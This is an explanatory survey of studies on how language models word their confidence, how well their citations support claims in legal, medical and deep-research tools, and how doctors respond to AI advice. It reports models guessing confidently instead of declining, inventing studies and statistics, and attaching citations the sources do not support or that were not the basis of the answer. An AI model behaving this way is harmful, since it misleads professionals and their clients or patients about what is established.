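In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Gabrielle Liu and Arman Cohan of Yale used resampling to give models a deliberately lenient test. A model only had to use each phrase consistently, even if it didn't use "probably" the way people do, so that a reader could in principle learn what it meant by each one. They ran 13 models on 11 sets of questions and told them to answer briefly and to hedge when unsure, at most once per sentence. For each sentence, they collected further answers to the same question and had another model judge which of them contradicted it. They took the share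 that did not contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence in it. They then averaged this confidence over every sentence with the same phrase to get the phrase's meaning for that model and type of question.

Within one set of questions, these meanings were fairly stable. When a phrase was used to estimate the model's internal confidence in a new sentence, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When the meanings came from a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If professional work follows the same pattern, a lawyer who has learned how much confidence a model's "probably" indicates on contract questions can't assume that it indicates the same on tax questions.

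The phrases also had very similar meanings. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation across phrases was only about 8% of their average. Liu and Cohan rule out near-uniform confidence as the explanation, because the models' internal confidence within a single task generally ranged from 0 to 1. Larger models used phrases more consistently from task to task but distinguished between them less.

Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a similar order from weakest to strongest. Much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Excluding unhedged sentences lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can learn something from whether these models hedge at all,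 but much less from whether the hedge is "possibly" or "probably".

Prompting didn't solve this. In an earlier study, telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty improved their wording, as judged by how people read the phrases. When Liu and Cohan tried the same kind of prompt on four models, the phrases became even closer in meaning. Their test used short answers with one hedge per sentence, so the results might differ for a ten-page memo or a discharge summary.

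### Does the wording match accuracy?

Duan and colleagues looked at accuracy directly. They gave models a list of phrases and asked them to include such phrases in their answers. They then fitted a value to each phrase that best predicted whether an answer was right. The table compares some of GPT-4o's values on science questions with those from the human dictionary.

| Phrase | Human meaning | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
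|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "can" | 0.57 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o's answers were correct more often when they included "I think" than when they included "very likely", even though most people take "very likely" as the stronger claim.

Duan and colleagues describe the fitted values as GPT-4o's confidence, but the procedure fits them to correct and incorrect answers, so they don't measure the model's internal confidence. The general disorder of the values is also better evidence than any single value. "Likely", for example, came out at 0.000, which would mean that answers worded that way were never right. That is hard to believe, and more probably reflects the fitting procedure or a shortage of examples.

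Even with human meanings, a model's wording helped somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Duan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer was worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 0.5. Human meanings scored above that in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the score was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to have slightly more confident wording. Fitting the meanings to the model raised this score to about 0.6. On science questions, the fitted meanings reached 0.70. A lawyer who used a signal of that strength to decide what to check first would do better than one who checked at random, but would still find many errors among the confident claims.

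For newer models, the best evidence is whether they answer at all, since giving a plain answer instead of declining expresses certainty. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, which ask about obscure facts such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They also tested a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system withheld the answer. The table shows the results without and then with the check. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

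| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

Without the check, three of the four models answered more than nine questions in ten, and two of those three were wrong almost as often as they were right. The check removed about two thirds of the errors for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions without it. So for many of the errors, the model's second attempt didn't match its first, which was a reason to hedge that the default answer didn't convey. The check also removed some correct answers, so a developer who cared only about the number of correct answers would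 have rejected it.

Stating the penalty in the question helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty, before any consistency check. The models also declined more often as the stated penalty increased, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores and would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, answering made sense only at 75% confidence or higher, yet the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

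The pattern continued into 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April, reached 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy on record for the test at the time, and the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it means that the model gave a wrong answer to nearly nine tenths of those instead of declining. Across the whole test, it answered a little under two in five questions wrongly.

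All of these models now have newer versions, so their error rates are out of date. The rates also come from tests designed to be hard, and a clinician asking about a common drug should see far fewer errors. The incentive to guess will remain as long as developers choose models by accuracy alone.

### Training a model to word its confidence

A developer could run a consistency check on every answer, but training the model to express the same information in a single draft would take less computation. Band and colleagues did this in 2024 with Llama 2 7B, a small model even at the time. They rewarded the model according to how well a reader could answer related questions after reading its text. This is difficult in practice because training can't reinforce statements like "I'm about 30% sure" if the model never writes them.

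The training process began with the model writing several long answers to the same question. Another model condensed these into one summary, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. A claim found in nearly every answer got firm wording, and a claim found in a few got a low percentage or a weak phrase. Training on these summaries taught the model to express in words how often a claim would appear if it answered the question repeatedly. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the wording according to how well readers' predictions turned out.

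The resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which the training did not include. This is encouraging for professional use, where questions rarely resemble those in a developer's training data.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train these models by rewarding correct answers alone, but Damani and colleagues argue that this encourages guessing, can damage calibration, and can lead to more false answers on other kinds of question. Their method has the model state a numerical confidence *q* after reasoning and combines the usual reward with a Brier score, so that a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²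 and a wrong one earns −*q*².

If the real chance of being right is *p* and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*. The reward is then *p*², which rises with accuracy, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, even though that answer is perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy and calibration together.

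The two methods suit different kinds of work. A single number at the end of a response may be enough for a question with one answer, such as which drug interacts with another. But it doesn't help a lawyer find the weak paragraph in a long memo. Band and colleagues' claim-by-claim wording is more useful there. Both methods also need training questions with known answers, because the reward is calculated by checking against the correct answer. Such questions are plentiful in trivia and mathematics but scarce in hazard analysis.

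## Do the cited sources support the claims?

The links that retrieval-based research tools attach to their answers usually open, but the linked pages sometimes don't support the sentences that cite them. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 3% of citations to well over half. The estimates vary partly because the products differ and partly because researchers define support differently.

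### How a reference gets into an answer

A retrieval system first searches its collection using keywords, a numerical representation of the question's meaning, or both. It passes the best matches to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from this material. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to answering with the book open. In many products, the model also attaches a reference to each claim as it writes. Other systems write the answer first and match sources to sentences afterwards.

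An answer can look well sourced even if any of these stages goes wrong. Search software usually ranks documents by how closely their text resembles the question, but in law the right authority also depends on the court and the date. In one test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that no court had overturned, but it relied on that case's description of the older law.

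AI tools can also favour sources that are easy to open. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists examined an AI-written review of research on cross-education, the effect by which training one limb strengthens the other. Of its 62 citations, 52 led to open-access sources. Two were preprints that differed meaningfully from the articles later published, and another two led only to general topic pages on a government website, so the specialists couldn't identify the studies being cited. A tool that favours open-access sources may miss the best trial on a question because the journal charges for access.

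A model can retrieve the right document and still misstate it. When Magesh and colleagues tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, one answer stated that, under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Another Westlaw answer attributed to a court a policy that the defendant had announced. Judges often describe a law or an argument at length before rejecting it, so a model can copy a passage accurately and still misreport the decision.

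The last stage, attaching the reference, gets harder in "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. These systems divide the work among several model-driven components, or agents. Typically, one summarises search results, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared this process to the game of telephone and traced errors in three open-source systems back to the agent that introduced them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in final reports. Most of those were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator used notes that had no source, omitted a reference, or gave only some of the references a sentence needed. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the documents behind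 them.

Agents that summarised one document at a time made far fewer mistakes. About 1% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent's single-document summaries contained mistakes, compared with 62% in AI-Q's summaries of everything a search returned. The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap. Hirsch and colleagues also used only 20 research questions and relied on a model to find the errors. The model's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

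### Four tests for a citation

Someone who checks a citation can ask four questions, each harder to answer than the one before:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it on the same topic as the claim?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Did the model use it to produce the claim?

In the invented compliance answer about the EU AI Act, the reference to Article 14(9) failed the first test, and the reference to Article 14(4)(a) failed the third.

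The existence of a cited source is the easiest thing to test on a large scale because software can look references up. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that covered 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fakes. That is about one in 24,000, although the rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. But a lookup can miss some fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a plan by Lexis to label the false authorities that courts discuss in their opinions, many of them from AI-assisted filings. The labels cover wholly fictional citations, fictional case names attached to real citations, and fictional quotations or holdings attributed to real cases. Anyone who looked up only the volume and page number would find a real case for every type except the wholly fictional citations.

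A shared topic is weak evidence that a source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared scientific claims with passages that people had judged to support or refute them. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary), the average overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. Software that matches words would therefore be about as likely to suggest a contradicting source as a supporting one.

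Support also comes in degrees. Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, describes its own benchmark, which distinguishes a passage that partially supports a reasonable inference from a claim whose real support is in a different authority. A source can also support a sentence without being good enough for the decision at hand. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore adds the question of whether the source's study design, date and population suit the user's situation. A trial in healthy young adults may support a sentence about a drug's safety and still be a poor basis for prescribing it to an 80-year-old.

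Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets its source or cites one that doesn't apply, such as a case from the wrong jurisdiction. Computer scientists usually check only whether the answer matches the documents the system retrieved, so they could accept an answer that a lawyer would reject.

### Citation recall and precision

To test whether citations support an answer's claims, evaluators first remove common knowledge and linking sentences, which don't need a source. They then summarise the results with two numbers. *Citation recall* is the share of the remaining claims that their citations support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

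Suppose a model drafts a memo with ten claims that need a source. It gives seven of them one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. A second model's memo makes the same ten claims, with three citations each. Nine of its claims have at least one citation that supports them, but only 12 of the 30 citations support their claims.

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
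| Claims needing a source | 10 | 10 |
| Claims with support | 6 | 9 |
| Citations | 7 | 30 |
| Citations that support their claim | 6 | 12 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 86% | 40% |

A lawyer with the second draft can find support for nearly everything in it, but may have to open up to 18 useless references to do so. With the first draft, the lawyer wastes little time on useless references but has to find sources for four claims. A model can easily raise precision by citing only its safest claims, or recall by adding references everywhere, but either approach lowers the other measure.

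The three systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested had citation recall of 59%, 29% and 7%. TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model throughout, scored lowest. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented but precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

Simple changes to AI-Q helped somewhat. On a larger set of 50 questions, replacing the agents' notes with extracts from the original pages raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by a similar amount. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so chance could account for part of the improvement.

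### Early audits in medicine and law

The Stanford researchers who argued that references let doctors protect themselves also tested how well seven models cited sources when answering 800 common medical questions (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*). Their software, SourceCheckup, judged about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors independently assessed some of the results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support.

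GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. These figures imply that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some responses. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only about one in six responses with five statements would be fully supported, whereas slightly more than half of all responses were. A clinician who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to check the rest of it closely.

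Magesh and colleagues ran a similar early audit in law. In spring 2024, they tested two tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis, which was then advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions covered general research, law that varies by place or time, simple facts about cases, and false premises, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from a solar panel. Legal experts scored the answers by hand. Another scorer, who worked only from the written criteria, agreed with the first verdict on 85% of a sample of 48.

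Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on 33%, and GPT-4 without retrieval on 43%. Accuracy was highest on questions with false premises and lower on the kinds lawyers normally ask, so the trick questions didn't drive these results. Answer length may have mattered more. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for errors.

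Lexis+ AI was much more useful than Ask Practical Law AI, although both hallucinated on 17% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, compared with 19% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI therefore gave almost as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones, and on most of the remaining questions it declined to answer, missed the point or cited no sources.

None of these percentages measures how often citations are bad. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or misused a source, and they scored citations only for answers that were otherwise correct. Their 17% and Wu and colleagues' 30% measure different things, although people often quote them together.

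### Later tests of medical and legal tools

Both audits are now dated. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published in LLRX, an online journal for law librarians and researchers, advises reading the legal study with caution because the tools it tested seem to be older versions. The article notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Westlaw added CoCounsel that August, both after Magesh and colleagues had finished testing.

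The best-known later test in law is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and a control group of lawyers. The specialist tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). That article gives the lawyers' score as 69%, while a Business Wire press release about Alexi gives it as 71%. ChatGPT could search the web, so every product tested could retrieve documents.

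These scores measure how often the answers were right, so they don't show whether the cited sources supported them. The specialist products may have been better at citing sources. According to the press release, Alexi was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* complained that the test left out all the market leaders.

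Retrieval seems to reduce errors in finished legal work. LLRX describes a randomised trial from late 2024 in which 127 law students did legal tasks with different tools. Those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents, produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students with no AI. Students who used a reasoning model without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more hallucinations.

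Giving models access to documents produced a comparable gain in accuracy in medicine. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* tested older models on 130 neurology questions, each asked four times. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly on its own and 87% with a collection of relevant documents. A different model that searched the open web reached 67%. The curated collection may have helped because it contained fewer poor sources than the open web, but the difference between 87% and 67% could also reflect the change of model.

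Longer medical documents still contain errors that a quick look wouldn't catch. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, researchers had a GPT model and a Gemini model draft updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer. The drafts looked plausible, but reviewers found 62 errors in GPT's and 36 in Gemini's. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from a study 15 times. Gemini reported 20 of 23 trial results correctly, compared with 16 of 26 for GPT, but Gemini was especially prone to presenting early findings as standard care. A reader who checked the source for one of those findings would see a real trial of the right drug, and might not notice that the trial was too preliminary to support the recommendation.

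### Links that work and claims that fail

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC published the broadest of these comparisons, *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions, and asked for reports with citations. Software split each report into sentences, paired them with their references, and checked whether each link opened. A model then judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. The table shows eight of the models.

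| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Citations supported their claims much less often, from 39% to 77% of the time among the eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three open-source models often failed to produce a cited report. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of any frontier model, but fewer than half of its citations supported their claims, so checking that links work is poor reassurance. Newer releases weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored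 11 points below GPT-5.2. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures describe spring 2026.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search by capping their tool calls. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
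| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a model combining more pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that single-document summaries are the most reliable. Alternatively, a model with more material may write more specific claims, which are harder to support. The tables don't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37% to 17%, looks unusually large after the slow decline before it. Still, both models did worse with ten calls than with two, so professionals can't assume that a "deeper" search setting produces better-sourced claims.

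Onweller and colleagues call the support score "factual accuracy", but a true claim could still fail because the judge marked a citation down whenever the cited page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left them uncertain. The software also treated a reference at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including some the reference may not have been meant to support. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and adjusted the judge accordingly, but a model made the final decision on every citation.

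### Why the same citations get different scores

In July 2026, Goo and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier affects the share of citations judged unsupported. Five verifiers checked answers from four open models, produced with and without two published systems for summarising scientific literature. For the same answers, the share ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. The paper also proposes a rule for flagging doubtful citations.

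Verifiers differ in how much evidence they require. Goo and colleagues measured this on 208 scientific claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They then ran three of the verifiers on 300 citations from the literature systems. The first two columns of numbers below come from the labelled claims, and the last is calculated from the published shares for the 300 citations.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged among 300 citations |
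|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 90% | 54% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 20 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 53 |

AttrScore accepts nearly all good citations and almost half of the bad ones. DeBERTa rejects nearly every bad citation, but also three quarters of the good ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that many of the extra citations a strict verifier flags are sound.

The verifiers also flagged different citations. Any two of them agreed on 83% to 92% of the 300, mostly because both accepted the citation. The published statistics imply that AttrScore, which flagged 13 citations, and GPT-4o, which flagged 20, had only 5 in common. AttrScore and DeBERTa shared 9, and GPT-4o and DeBERTa shared 11. Two hospitals that used different verifiers to choose which references to check would get mostly different lists.

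If researchers knew how often a verifier made each kind of mistake, they could correct its score. Let *f* be the share of citations it flags, *a* the share of supported citations it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of unsupported ones it catches. If *u* is the true share of unsupported citations, then

*f* = *ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*, which gives *u* = (*f* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

Suppose a verifier flags 12% of citations as unsupported. If it wrongly flags 8% of supported citations (*a*) and correctly flags 88% of unsupported ones (*b*), the true rate of unsupported citations is (0.12 − 0.08)/(0.88 − 0.08), or 5%. The uncorrected 12% is more than twice the true rate.

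This correction works only if the error rates were measured on the same sort of text as the citations being checked. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 75% of supported claims in the labelled set, but it flagged only 18% of all 300 citations. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, and the same happens with the other two verifiers. The labelled claims were evidently much harder to judge than the citations in the systems' answers. So nobody can tell which of the three scores is closest to the truth without having people label a sample of the 300 citations.

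To compare products, buyers would therefore need to know which verifier produced each figure, how strict it was, its error rates against human labels on similar documents, and how much of each source it received. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting sources down to their opening text makes the unsupported rate look several times higher, because the support may come later. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for the topic test and don't mention a limit for the support test. The unit also matters, because a rate per answer will usually be higher than a rate per claim. Leaving out uncited claims hides low recall.

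Comparisons across studies fail on most of these points. Goo and colleagues gave their small open models a fixed set of passages, which removed errors from searching. Their failure rate of 3% to 18% therefore does not show that small open models cite better than frontier ones, even though 23% to 61% of citations failed for Onweller and colleagues' frontier models. Differences within one study are safer evidence because the same verifier judged every model, although a model acting as judge may favour output that resembles its own. The drop with more tool calls is safer still because it compares each model with itself.

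### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation can support the claim and still be unfaithful if the model answered from its training and added the source afterwards. A faithful citation can also be wrong. Lexis+ AI cited a Missouri case for a law that the case had struck down, and it may well have taken its description of the law from the judgment itself.

Faithfulness, or whether the model actually based a claim on the source it cites, hardly matters once a reader has checked that claim. A lawyer who opens the case and finds the holding there can rely on it, however the model produced the sentence. Faithfulness matters more when someone uses a model's past performance to decide how much to check next time. Suppose a drug's safety label changes. A model that works from the retrieved label should change its answer too, but one that works from its training could repeat the old advice and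 cite the new label, even if its earlier citations all supported its answers.

Readers can't tell the two apart, because the text is the same either way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) therefore examines the internal workings of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it answers simple factual questions. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and told the model to cite the document only if it had used it. They then copied internal values from one run into the other (activation patching) and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence with a full stop.

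Whether the model cited a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda depended largely on matching names. Early parts of the network detected "Uganda" in the document and linked it to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. One would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

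Van Dort and Heuss could also add or remove citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the parts of the network that promoted citing, by a factor of 1.2, restored more than 90% of missing citations and left the answers almost unchanged. Weakening the parts that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a slight loss of accuracy. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes in this model.

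Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model arrived at its answers, so their results don't prove how its answers and citations are connected. They also studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time. On questions that required several documents, the model cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of cases, and in 2.4% after they strengthened certain parts of the model. Larger models in commercial research tools may connect their answers and citations more closely, or may rely on other shortcuts.

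Researchers can get some evidence of where an answer came from, without access to the model's internals, by changing the retrieved text and checking whether the answer changes. A hospital could try this on its own tool by altering a dose in a test copy of a guideline. If the tool still gave the original dose and cited the altered guideline for it, the dose must have come from somewhere else.

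## How professionals respond to confidence signals and sources

Professionals can misuse AI advice by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right answer gets less attention because it results in the same mistake the professional would have made without AI. To measure both errors, researchers need to know what the professional would have answered alone, what the AI answered, and which answer was correct, but few experiments record all three. Most experiments on professionals have tested doctors, usually with written cases.

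### What wrong advice does to doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

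Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which doctors had received advice containing errors. Doctors given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap came from the other three cases, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points per case. Some doctors may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

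The trial measured the harm of bad advice compared with good advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial therefore shows that the course didn't prevent the harm, but not whether the course reduced it.

Other trials measured the net effect of access to AI, and their results vary widely. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also from Pakistan, doctors with a language model scored 71.4% and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a third trial, described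 in Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues' *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), GPT-4 raised 92 doctors' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

The trials may have used different cases and graders, so comparing the first trial's 73.3% with the 42.6% doesn't establish that even badly flawed AI is better than none. Doctors who score 74% unaided also have less room to improve than doctors who score 43%.

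### When a citation seems to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on sources, which involved dermatologists. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with linked citations. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

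Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. (Every doctor saw CORA's advice, so some of the gain could have come simply from a second look at the question.)

The doctors' ratings of the sources predicted how they used the advice. The table covers cases where either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Did the doctor think a source supported CORA's answer? | Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted the correct advice | Doctor right, CORA wrong: gave up the correct answer |
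|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer about two thirds of the time when they thought a source supported a wrong one, but nearly always kept their own answer when they saw no such support. The doctors had looked at the sources and still misjudged them, which shows why unsupported citations are dangerous.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the sources themselves. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but doctors who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more highly. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad sources to the same answers could test whether better sources make an answer more convincing.

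Trusting supported answers was still sensible. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw at least one supporting source, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. Among the cases in the table where doctors perceived support, there were 93 corrected mistakes and 15 new ones. But trusting these answers fails when a source only appears to support a wrong one, and busy doctors who don't have to rate each source will probably miss even more of these cases.

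### Right answers that doctors reject

In the same experiment, doctors ended up with more wrong answers from rejecting good advice than from accepting bad advice. CORA was right and the doctor's first answer wrong in 171 decisions, and in 61 of them the doctor didn't adopt the correct answer. Doctors gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in only 17 decisions. They made each mistake in about 35% of the decisions where it was possible, but they had many more chances to reject good advice because CORA was usually right.

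The published counts imply that CORA alone would have answered about 87.5% of the questions correctly, five percentage points more than the doctors did with its help. When CORA and a doctor disagreed and the doctor saw no supporting source, CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 cases in the table. The doctors mostly ignored CORA in those cases, and so avoided 23 errors but missed 33 corrections.

Other trials show the same pattern. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points more than doctors who could consult it. In the trial from Pakistan comparing doctors with and without a model, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, asked poor questions or not consulted the model at all. Sánchez notes that Goh and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations.

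These comparisons favour the model in that written cases include all the relevant facts and have an answer that graders agree on. In a clinic, a doctor may reject advice because of something the patient said that the model was never given. CORA's questions also came from public collections, which a model may have seen in training.

Barone and colleagues want evaluations of AI assistance to count missed corrections as well as errors that the AI introduced.

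### A traffic light from other models

Ideally, a warning would make doctors doubt wrong advice but not correct advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

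Half the doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best evidence that a confidence signal can help professionals, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the interval runs from barely noticeable to very large. The doctors also received ChatGPT's average accuracy and the case-by-case rating together. The rating probably produced most of the benefit, since a doctor can't use average accuracy to identify which of six answers is wrong, but only a trial that tested the two separately could confirm that.

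The rating may have looked better than it would in practice because the three models were judging errors that people had planted. Models trained on similar text may make the same errors themselves, and would then give a green light to a wrong answer they all share.

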